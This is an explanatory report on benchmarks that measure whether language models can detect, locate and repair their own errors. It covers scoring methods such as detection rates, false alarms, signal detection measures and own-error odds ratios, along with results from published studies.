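# Self-critique benchmarks: measuring whether a language model can detect its own errors

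## What a self-critique test measures

A self-critique test measures how well a language model can judge its own work. The model answers a question, and the tester asks it to check its answer. The tester then compares the model's judgement with the correct verdict, known from another source. Researchers have run such tests since at least 2022, mostly on arithmetic word problems, logic puzzles, trivia and short programs, because testers can establish for certain whether those answers are right.

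### A worked example

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) includes several such dialogues in full. In one, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 is given a problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Christina has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not come. Each bag costs $2, and the model has to calculate how much she will spend. It subtracts the four absent friends, multiplies the remaining twelve by 0.75, gets nine bags and answers $18. The tester then writes, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model replies that it made a mistake and gives a new total of $24.

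The *verdict* is the model's statement that its answer was wrong. The *ground truth* is the independently established fact of whether the answer is right. Here it comes from the answer key, which gives $24 for 12 bags (0.75 × 16). The verdict and the new answer are therefore correct, but the explanation is wrong. It attributes the error to using 0.75 bags per invited guest, a figure given in the question. The actual error, which the explanation omits, was subtracting the absent guests twice.

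In a second dialogue, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the model correctly calculates that 30 days' worth cost $75. When the tester sends the same request, the model again reports a mistake and changes the answer to $37.50, which is a false alarm. A tester who had tried only the gift bags problem would have had a much better opinion of GPT-3.5. In a third dialogue, about sheep, the model apologises for its mistake, redoes the calculation, gets the same right answer and reports no problems. A benchmark needs a rule for scoring mixed responses like this one.

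### Five abilities under one name

Researchers often use "self-correction" for everything that happened in the gift-bag dialogue. It covers at least four abilities, and a fifth belongs with them although it comes into play before the model has answered:

- *Detection* is saying that an answer is wrong when it is wrong.
- *Location* is pointing to the step where the reasoning first went wrong.
- *Explanation* is giving the actual reason why that step is wrong.
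- *Repair* is replacing the wrong answer with a right one.
- *Calibrated confidence* is stating beforehand a probability of success that matches the results. Of the questions to which a model gives 70%, it should get about 70% right.

A model can be good at detecting its own errors and bad at repairing them, or the reverse. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured the two skills separately on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 got 168 problems wrong and, when asked to judge those answers, called 81.5% of them wrong. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, got 148 wrong and caught only 10.1%. Yet when Li asked both models to check and correct the same answers, Haiku fixed 29.1% and GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8%. Haiku fixed 43 answers but had called only 15 wrong, so it must have fixed at least 28 that it had judged correct. It may have done this just by solving the problems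 again. Both models are old, and Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have had a perfect detection score.

When a model has to locate an error, the prompt often reveals that there is one. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a prompt that states that the model's final answer is incorrect, requests the number of one step, and forbids the model to solve the problem again. The model has to name the step where the error began, which may come well before the error becomes visible, since a misread question can look fine for several steps.

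Telling a model where an error is does not always help it much in fixing the error. According to *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini fixed 16.9% of wrong answers when it was told only that they were wrong, and 19.9% when it was also given a separate detector's hints about which words were suspect.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, sometimes leave an error in the working and then give the right final answer without mentioning the correction, as *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes. A tester who looks only for an admission of error will count this as a failure to detect the error.

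Psychologists have an older version of this division, which AI researchers now use too. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, divides intelligence into ten faculties. One is metacognition, which covers what a system knows about its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking. The framework puts error monitoring, "the ability to notice when errors are made", under monitoring, together with confidence calibration. It puts error correction under control, because correcting an error means changing what one does.

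Burnell and colleagues cite Nelson's 1990 work for both monitoring and control. That year, the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens published a theory of how people judge their own memory, with two levels of thought. The upper level monitors the lower one by receiving information from it, and controls it by changing what it does. A student who feels unsure about a chapter is monitoring, and a student who therefore rereads it is exercising control. Detection, location and stated confidence count as monitoring, and repair counts as control. Explanation has no separate entry under either. Burnell and colleagues also list metacognition among the areas where existing benchmarks leave large gaps.

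### Why anyone wants to know

Self-critique matters in practice because models do work that no person checks. An agent is a model that carries out a task through many actions, such as editing files or sending messages. Each action builds on earlier ones, so if the agent doesn't notice a mistake, its later actions build on that mistake. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that overconfidence leads agents to poor decisions, and reports mixed findings on whether models know the limits of their own knowledge.

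Developers also use models to grade the output of models, because people cannot read all of it. If the grader is the same model that wrote the output, or a closely related one, it may have the same blind spots. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another survey, cites shared blind spots as a reason self-correction makes answers worse, especially in smaller models. If an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, self-examination will not supply the missing fact.

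Accurate self-critique matters even more in training, because some methods use a model's judgement of its own answers to decide which behaviour to reinforce. A model that approves its own mistakes can then learn to make more of them. But models may also be able to learn better judgement. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after being explicitly trained to do so, and they could also check other models' solutions.

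### The early experiments

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is an early large study from Anthropic. The researchers had models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) answer trivia questions, arithmetic problems and programming tasks. Then they showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could measure the probability it gave to "true", which they called P(True).

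With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was badly calibrated and tended to sit near 50%, but with 20 examples it became reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the same question also helped, mostly when the answers were short. Answers to which the largest model assigned a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. But the models had more trouble judging their own answers than judging those of smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model is overconfident about them.

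They also trained models to estimate the probability of answering a question correctly before seeing any answer, and called this P(IK), for "I know". After training on trivia alone, the largest model could separate the trivia questions it would get right from the others with a score of 0.864, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This ability generalized poorly to Lambada, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage and the same model scored 0.606.

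A year later, Huang and colleagues tested whether checking improves a model's answers. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again. On GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. When the experimenters used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was right, its accuracy rose to 89.7%. That figure overstates the model's ability to correct itself, because with the key the model never revises a right answer, and on a five-option question each failed attempt leaves fewer options to choose from.

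Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 questions, so its initial accuracy of 95.5% means 191 right answers and nine wrong ones. Revision could raise the score by at most 4.5 points, but it could also make any of the 191 correct answers wrong. A model could catch most of its nine errors and still score lower after revision, so accuracy after revision is a poor guide to error detection.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding errors and fixing them separately. Its dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that change hands. For four kinds of puzzle, at least three people marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for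 the fifth. A model scored a point only if it named exactly the first wrong step, or correctly answered that there was none. GPT-4 had the best overall score, 52.9%.

To test fixing, the experimenters marked the location of the error, and PaLM 2 went back to the marked step, wrote a different one and continued from there. On the shuffled-objects puzzles, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers and made 6.7% of the right ones wrong. Going back to a random step corrected 20.4% of the wrong answers, so much of the gain probably came from just trying again. But going back to the marked step did better on all five puzzles. *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* (Tyen, 2024) suggests that models fail to correct errors largely because they fail to find them.

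GPT-4 scored 52.9% by looking for PaLM 2's mistakes, so that figure is not a self-critique score. PaLM 2, the only model that judged its own work, reached 24.7% at best, and Tyen and colleagues expect its results to be biased for that reason. A solution can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Of the 300 logical-deduction solutions, 294 contained a mistake but only 255 ended in a wrong answer, so at least 39 did this. A tester therefore needs one ground truth for the answer and another for the reasoning.

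The score is also out of date. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata ran BIG-Bench Mistake on newer models. OpenAI's o3 scored between 64% and 92%, depending on the puzzle, against 17% to 62% for GPT-4. GPT-4's score also varies widely with the format. In Tyen and colleagues' experiment, it reached 90.7% on the shuffled objects when it reasoned about each step in turn. On logical deduction, it scored only 10.3% with the same method, but 67.7% when it answered only yes or no at each step.

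By 2024, the published results badly contradicted each other. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the reported successes and checked what information the models had. Two well-known methods had revealed information about the correct answers. RCI used the correct answers to leave an answer alone if it was already right, and Reflexion based its feedback on a comparison with the correct answer.

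A third method, Self-Refine, had started from weak first prompts, which left easy improvements for the second attempt. Huang and colleagues had already shown how much this could matter on one of Self-Refine's tasks, writing a text that uses a long list of given words. In the original experiment, self-correction raised coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues added a plain instruction to include all the words, the first attempt reached 81.8%, and self-correction lowered coverage to 75.1%.

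After these exclusions, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself in general tasks. They make an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where each name can be checked separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and after training on large amounts of feedback. They identify feedback as the bottleneck and recommend that researchers measure its quality directly, for example as accuracy in detecting errors.

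### Two positions

This work led to two positions: that models cannot find their own errors, and that they can if prompted properly. Huang and colleagues come close to the first when they write that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues for the second, and the results of Kadavath and colleagues with examples in the prompt suggest the same. So does a more recent experiment by Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. They had eight models write their reasoning as separate steps, one thought at a time, and used the answer key to tell the models which answers were wrong. The models then located their own errors more reliably than in continuous reasoning and corrected 34% more of the wrong solutions.

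Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the tests measure. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, while Huang and colleagues measured accuracy after the model rewrote its answers. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Samanta and colleagues told the model whether its answer was correct and tested what it did next. Prompt wording alone can also change a result substantially. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round in which the prompt asked for any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain.

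So whether a model can detect its own errors depends on how the tester builds the test. It matters whether the model made the errors while answering or the tester planted them in its text, how many right answers are mixed in with the wrong ones, what the prompt reveals, and which of the five abilities the test scores.

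## Scoring: missed errors, false alarms and repairs

A model that checks its own answers can approve a wrong answer or reject a right one, so a tester has to count four outcomes. Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions, got 900 right, and then judged every answer:

| | Answer is wrong | Answer is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges it wrong | 60 (detected errors) | 90 (false alarms) | 150 |
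| Model judges it right | 40 (missed errors) | 810 (approved right answers) | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

These counts give four rates:

- The *detection rate* is the share of wrong answers that the model judges wrong: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of right answers that the model judges wrong: 90 of 900, or 10%.
- *Precision* is the share of alarms that are true: 60 of 150, or 40%.
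- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the detection rate and the share of right answers that the model approves: (60% + 90%) / 2, or 75%.

Papers that borrow from psychology often treat a right answer as the thing to detect. In those papers, a "false alarm" is a wrong answer that the model approved, which counts as a missed error in this report.

The model's verdicts are correct 870 times out of 1,000, or 87%. A model that marked every answer as correct would score 90%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin flip. Precision matters most to whoever has to act on the alarms. Here 60% of the alarms are false, even though the false alarm rate is only 10%, because correct answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one.

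*LUCID* (2026) describes a model that rated steps of reasoning as sound or unsound. After a round of correction, its ratings were 85.7% accurate, but it caught only 20.2% of the unsound steps, and its balanced accuracy was 56.0%. These figures imply that about 91% of the steps were sound, so rating every step as sound would have given higher accuracy.

### What revision does to accuracy

Suppose the model then revises the 150 answers it judged wrong. It corrects half of the 60 that were actually wrong, which gains 30 right answers. It also introduces errors into a third of the 90 that were right, which loses 30, so final accuracy is still 90%.

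The general formula needs five quantities. A₁ is the accuracy before revision, *d* the detection rate, *r* the repair rate (the share of detected errors that the model turns into right answers), *f* the false alarm rate, and *s* the share of falsely accused answers that the model spoils. Of the answers that start right, the model spoils a share *fs* and keeps the rest. Of the answers that start wrong, it fixes a share *dr*. Accuracy after revision is therefore

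A₂ = A₁(1 − *fs*) + (1 − A₁)*dr*

Revision helps only if *dr*/*fs* is greater than A₁/(1 − A₁). This threshold rises with starting accuracy, so a more accurate model has to be better at checking for revision to help. At a starting accuracy of 50%, the model has to fix a larger share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones. At 90%, the share it fixes must be more than nine times the share it spoils, and at 99%, more than 99 times. With the rates in the example, a model that starts at 60% rises to 70%, and one that starts at 97% falls to 94.7%.

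Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived the same relation using the share of right answers that stay right (1 − *fs*) and the share of wrong answers that become right (*dr*). They simply asked models the same question again. On GSM8K, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1% and lowered GPT-4 Turbo's from 93.6% to 92.1%, so the small model looks like the better self-corrector.

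Llama fixed a larger share of its wrong answers than GPT-4 Turbo (44.9% against 23.9%) but kept a smaller share of its right ones (91.7% against 96.8%). If the two models had swapped these rates, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy would have dropped further, to 88.7%, and Llama's would still have improved, to 75.7%. Much of the contrast therefore comes from the models' different initial accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo's few errors were probably also harder to fix.

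Other results fit the formula. When Samanta and colleagues had models judge their own answers without the answer key, the models fixed 10.8% of the wrong answers and broke 3.9% of the right ones. At those rates, revision helps a model whose starting accuracy is below about 73% and harms a more accurate one. On the materials-science problems of *MatSciBench* (2025), self-correction by five models without long reasoning worsened 342 answers and improved 233. The loss was 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones, where fewer answers were right to begin with. False alarms caused 69.6% of the changes from right to wrong.

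The formula assumes that a model changes only the answers it has judged wrong. Claude 3 Haiku didn't do this in Li's experiment, where it also fixed answers it had approved. But the assumption held almost exactly in one part of *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), where a model judged how two sentences relate logically. On the items labelled neutral, the model changed 72.7% of the errors it had detected and 40.1% of the right answers it had wrongly flagged, but at most 0.2% of the answers it had approved. When it changed a detected error, the new answer was right 89.6% of the time, which makes the repair rate about 65%. Accuracy rose from 59.4% to 66.1%. Testers can check the assumption only if they record the model's verdict as well as its revised answer.

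### The threshold problem

A tester can raise a model's detection rate by telling it to be suspicious, but this usually raises the false alarm rate too. Yang and colleagues tried different prompts on Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over three datasets. When the prompt repeated the question, the model fixed 29.3% of its wrong answers and kept 90.9% of its right ones. With a prompt that encouraged criticism, it fixed 48.7% of its wrong answers but kept only 67.8% of its right ones. With a prompt that encouraged confidence, it fixed only 14.6% of its wrong answers but kept 96.2% of its right ones.

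Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*. Their models checked proofs that other models had written for competition problems, but a model that checks its own work also has to set a threshold. One widely used prompt, which requires a strict step-by-step check, made most models catch nearly all flawed proofs but also reject many correct ones. It cut the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 27.3%.

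Naik and colleagues then had a coding agent search for prompts that would make GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, find the error in each of 140 flawed proofs. A detection counted only if the model's explanation matched an annotation of the actual error. Another model had written these annotations with access to a correct proof, and the researchers inspected 15 of them.

The strictest single prompt, "Extreme Skeptic", tells the model to assume that a proof is wrong and to reject it at any doubt. It found 108 of the 140 errors. A set of twelve prompts together found all but three, so other prompts caught at least 29 errors that the strictest one missed. Some of the twelve tell the model what to check instead of only telling it to be strict. One has it look for counterexamples to each lemma, and another has it try to repair the proof and reject it if it needs repairs.

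But a checker that rejected a proof whenever any of the twelve prompts did would also repeat every prompt's false alarms. Single prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Even if each prompt rejected only 10% of correct proofs, independently of the others, the checker would reject 72% of them.

So Naik and colleagues searched for a second set of prompts, this time rewarding balanced accuracy, and accepted a proof if at least eight of twelve verdicts approved it. On a benchmark of 1,000 proofs, which includes the 200 used in the search, GPT-OSS-120B missed 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the correct ones. Both rates were higher without this combination of prompts. Running the best single prompt twelve times and counting votes worked less well, so the variety of the prompts helped.

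### Separating sensitivity from strictness

Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades using signal detection theory. Applied to self-critique, the theory assumes that the model gives each answer a suspicion score and labels the answer wrong when the score passes some threshold. Wrong answers score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of correct answers. The model's *sensitivity* is how far apart the two sets of scores lie, and its strictness is where it sets the threshold.

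If suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, with the same spread, the distance between the two averages is

*d*′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the model in the example, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so *d*′ is about 1.53. Zero would mean that the model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones at all.

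The same model could be more lenient or stricter without any change in *d*′. The table shows what would happen to the 1,000 answers, if it still repairs half of the errors it detects and spoils a third of the answers it falsely accuses:

| | Lenient | Original | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors detected, of 100 | 30 | 60 | 84 |
| False alarms, of 900 | 18 | 90 | 270 |
| Precision | 63% | 40% | 24% |
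| Accuracy of the verdicts | 91% | 87% | 71% |
| Balanced accuracy | 64% | 75% | 77% |
| Accuracy after revision | 90.9% | 90.0% | 85.2% |

The strict version has the highest balanced accuracy, while the lenient one has the highest accuracy after revision. The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm, so no score can be used to choose it for every use.

A real comparison comes from Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. The models did not see their own answers, so this tests self-knowledge rather than self-critique, but the scoring is the same. The two middle columns follow from the rates that Park and colleagues published:

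| Model | Questions answered correctly | "No" when its answer was wrong | "No" when its answer was right | Accuracy of the self-judgements | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | about 23% | about 5% | 84.7% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | about 12% | about 3% | 90.7% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | about 48% | about 16% | 81.9% | 0.95 |

All three models would have judged themselves more accurately by always answering "yes". Gemini 3 Flash had the most accurate self-judgements and the lowest sensitivity, because it rarely answered "no" and was rarely wrong. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about the same sensitivity, but Claude flagged twice as large a share of its errors as GPT-5.2 did, and three times as large a share of its correct answers. A benchmark that reported only the share of errors detected would rank Claude far ahead. Newer models have since replaced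 all three.

If a model gives a graded confidence instead of a yes or no, the tester can try every threshold and plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate. The *area under the curve* is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen wrong answer lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. Chance is 0.5, and the model in the example would score about 0.86. Kadavath and colleagues' 0.864 for trivia questions is a score of this kind. Cacioli (2026) points out in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that this measure differs from calibration. A model that states 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

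The area under the curve doesn't depend on the threshold, but *The future of metacognition research* notes that it varies with performance on the task itself. If one test is harder than another, a difference in the area may not reflect a difference in self-monitoring. Psychologists developed *meta-d*′ to correct for this. In their experiments, a person decides between two alternatives, such as whether a faint dot was present or absent, and then says how confident they are. *d*′ measures how well the person tells the two alternatives apart, and meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same pattern of confidence. The M-ratio is meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′. Confidence captures all the information behind the decision when the ratio is 1, as Liu and colleagues explain, and loses some of it when the ratio is below 1.

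This correction is imperfect even for people. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) compared 17 measures on six large human datasets. All 17 fell when Rahnev deliberately corrupted some of the confidence ratings, so they do track something real. But many depended strongly on task performance, and most had poor test-retest reliability. *Measuring metacognitive performance* reaches similar conclusions about the M-ratio, although the M-ratio depends less on performance than the difference between meta-*d*′ and *d*′ does.

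A more basic problem for language models is that most of these measures need a choice between two alternatives, which a model doesn't make when it answers an open question. Cacioli first applied the M-ratio to open trivia questions by treating the correctness of the answer as the choice. But then *d*′ and meta-*d*′ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio has to be close to 1 whatever the model does. The revised paper instead measures what fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is removed by knowing the model's confidence.

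The revision also corrected the grading, which changed the main result. The automatic grader had often failed to recognise right answers inside longer sentences. Compared with human grading, it had marked 53% of one model's right answers wrong, and 26% of another's. Under the old grades, ranking the four models by how informative their confidence was gave the exact reverse of ranking them by accuracy. After the correction, this inverse relationship was weaker on one dataset and absent on the other. All four are small open models from 2024 or earlier, but the same grading problem can affect any self-critique score, because when the grader marks a right answer wrong, the model's correct approval of that answer is counted as a missed error.

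### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) is a current benchmark with a simpler score. It has 524 items in six areas, including learning made-up words, attention and comparing numbers. In five of the areas, the model answers a question, then must decide whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet on it. The sixth mainly tests whether the model asks for help before it answers. The main score is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn. This is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, so balanced accuracy is 50% plus half the score.

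Cacioli tested 20 models and described three profiles. Five models, four of them versions of Google's Gemini, kept nearly all their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, even in areas where it had got everything right. Eight models withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average difference, at 39.4 points. The remaining six models fit none of these profiles consistently.

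This score does not separate sensitivity from strictness. The lenient, original and strict versions of the model in the example are equally sensitive but would score 28, 50 and 54 points. So the models that kept everything may have had no information about their errors, or had some and not used it. Cacioli acknowledges that the keep-or-withdraw question "may measure response style as much as monitoring". The profiles also depend heavily on the chosen cut-offs, since shifting these by five points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models.

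Differences between areas can also depend on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93 points on comparing numbers and 8.3 on learning made-up words, which Cacioli takes as evidence that self-monitoring varies by area. But Sonnet got 97.7% of the 88 number items right, so its detection rate there is based on two wrong answers.

Cacioli also reports that the rankings by accuracy and by self-monitoring are largely inverted. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, came 13th on accuracy and second on self-monitoring. But the correlation across the models is 0.16, which is weak and positive, so it doesn't show an inversion. The paper also cites the reversed ranking from Cacioli's trivia experiments as support, but that ranking did not hold under the corrected grading.

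### Grading a critique by the repair

The scores described so far ignore the model's reasons. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had people assess critiques from CriticBench, an earlier benchmark that grades a critique only by its verdict. The verdict was correct in 81.3% of cases, but nearly a third of those correct verdicts (26.0% of all cases) came with a poor critique.

RealCritic asks the model to critique a solution and write a corrected one, and counts the critique as good if the new answer is right. This avoids grading the critique itself, which would need a person or another model. The benchmark covers five mathematics datasets and three sets of multiple-choice questions.

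Tang and colleagues tested six models, all from 2024. After self-critique, five of them were less accurate than before, by between 1.8 and 5.1 points on average. GPT-4o lost 4.6. Only o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, improved, by 3.3 points. Tang and colleagues call this strong self-improvement, but the results on the separate datasets make that doubtful. Most of the gain came from two datasets where o1-mini's first answers were unusually bad:

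| Dataset | o1-mini's first answers | o1-mini after self-critique | Other models' first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 68.1% | 87.5% | 86.7–94.3% |
| College Math | 20.1% | 44.1% | 40.1–46.2% |

After self-critique, o1-mini lost 23.1 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 28.0 points on questions from science and engineering courses. Both drops brought it roughly to the other models' scores before self-critique. Without these two datasets, it lost an average of 2.9 points.

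Grading by repair also mixes the ability to critique a solution with the ability to solve the problem. A model can ignore the original solution, solve the problem again and get credit for a good critique. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and checked the outputs to discourage this, but solving ability still affects the score. When they gave models other models' solutions to GSM8K problems, half of them right, GPT-4o reached a correct answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 94.9% when it solved the same problems alone. Four of the other five models also did better alone.

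### Revision compared with a second attempt

A tester can check whether revision adds anything by comparing the model's revised answers with new ones it gives without seeing its first answers. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* and also had crowdworkers revise answers to the same questions. They used 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, 250 questions about the order of events, and 908 film reviews for which the model had to guess the reviewer's rating from 1 to 10.

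Five models were each run ten times. On the mathematics questions, four models did about equally well whether they revised or started afresh. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse when it revised, scoring 80.9% against 82.9%. On the film ratings, all five did worse when they revised. Claude's average squared error was 1.59 when it started afresh and 2.05 when it revised.

Tao and colleagues conclude that revision without outside information is just another attempt, influenced by the first. They write that no model gained significantly from seeing its earlier answer, but their results include one statistically significant gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% with revision and 53.0% without on the questions about the order of events.

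The crowdworkers improved on all three tasks. Their average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0% in mathematics and from 38.2% to 40.0% on the event-order task, and their squared error on the film ratings fell from 2.43 to 2.00. This suggests that people revise better than these models. But the researchers ran the control only on the models, so some of the human gain may also come from a second try.

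The prompt may also have disadvantaged the models by encouraging them to change answers. It presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues instead told the models to revise a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models changed far fewer ratings, and their accuracy still fell, but by less.

The five models date from 2024 and early 2025. Tao and colleagues also tested two newer models, which are no longer current either, on the mathematics questions, but did not compare revision with a fresh attempt. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.8% to 96.4% after revision, and GPT-5.2's fell from 84.2% to 83.1%.

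The mathematics results do show some error detection. The five main models changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, but this hardly improved their accuracy. To test repair on its own, Tao and colleagues told the models after each answer whether it was right or wrong, without revealing the correct option. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would repair 33.3% of its errors:

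| Model | Accuracy of first answers | Errors repaired when told the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 94.8% | 41.3% |

Two models did much worse than guessing. They may have repeated their first answer despite being told it was wrong, or chosen another tempting wrong option. DeepSeek R1 did best, but it made few errors, and those may have been the hardest to repair. Even when it was correctly told which of its answers were wrong, Mistral Large improved only from 75.0% to 77.6%.

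## Errors the model made itself, compared with errors of other models

A *natural error* is a mistake that a model makes while answering questions normally. To collect natural errors, a tester runs the model on a set of questions, grades the answers, and saves their exact text so that every later test uses the same answers. The tester then opens a new conversation, shows the model a question with its saved answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. This *fresh context* contains no record of how the model reached the answer, and usually doesn't indicate who wrote it.

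### Three explanations for a low detection rate

Suppose a model judges 100 of its own wrong answers and approves 75 of them, so its detection rate is 25%. The errors may be so hard to spot that any judge would miss most of them, the model may approve almost everything it sees, or it may be more lenient with its own errors than with other models' errors, which is the *own-error effect*. We can't tell from this rate alone which explanation is right.

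A crossed design can separate them. Several models answer the same questions, and then every model judges every model's wrong answers with the same prompt. This made-up example gives the share of wrong answers that each of three judges approves:

| Judge | Model A's errors | Model B's errors | Model C's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Model B | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Model C | 25% | 25% | 75% |

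An ordinary self-critique test would produce only the three figures on the diagonal (90%, 75% and 75%), which don't distinguish B from C. C judges the other models' work strictly, while B approves at least half of every model's work. A and B also approve C's errors more often than most, so C's errors are harder to spot than A's or B's.

Researchers measure the own-error effect using odds. The odds of approval are the share of answers approved divided by the share rejected, so 75% approval corresponds to odds of 3, and 25% to odds of 1/3. An *odds ratio* is one set of odds divided by another. C's odds of approving its own errors are nine times its odds of approving A's or B's, partly because C's errors are hard to detect. A's odds of approving C's errors are three times its odds of approving B's, and B's odds of approving C's errors are three times its odds of approving A's. Dividing nine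 by three leaves an own-error effect of three. The effect is also three for A and for B, which is not obvious from the raw percentages.

An odds ratio of three can correspond to an increase in the approval rate from 25% to 50%, from 50% to 75%, or from 75% to 90%, so it does not mean that the model approves its own errors three times as often.

### A crossed design with medical images

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, used a crossed design to test six small open vision-language models, three of which specialize in medicine. The questions came from five datasets of medical images and asked, for example, which organ an image shows or which side an abnormality is on. Because a right answer can be worded in many ways, another language model compared each answer with the reference answer. A human expert who graded 100 of the answers agreed with that model on 98.

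Each model first judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models approved 71.0% of their wrong answers, a detection rate of 29%. They tended to approve answers whether right or wrong. Their balanced accuracy was about 55%, which means they approved right answers only about ten percentage points more often than wrong ones.

Phi-4-Multimodal approved the fewest of its own errors, but it also approved different answers to the same question. Jin and colleagues took questions on which it had approved one answer but given a different one on another attempt, and asked it to judge the other answer too. It approved both answers in 187 of 255 cases. In 68 of the 255 cases, one answer was "yes" and the other "no", and it approved both 63 times. The model was probably unsure about these questions, since it had answered them in two ways, but when it approves both "yes" and "no", its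 approval gives no information about which is correct.

The 71.0% figure also applies only to a hard kind of question. When five models judged their own answers, the share of their errors that they approved was 22 to 34 percentage points lower for ordinary images than for medical images.

For the crossed comparison, all six models judged all 20,394 wrong answers, without being told who had written them. This gave 122,364 verdicts. The researchers analysed them with a logistic regression, which models the odds of approval. It had separate terms for each judge's general leniency, for how easily each model's errors win approval, and for each judge's extra leniency to its own errors. All six judges had a clear own-error effect:

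| Judge | Own wrong answers approved | Own-error odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 3.17 | 2.81–3.58 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 5.38 | 4.68–6.19 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 2.37 | 2.11–2.67 |
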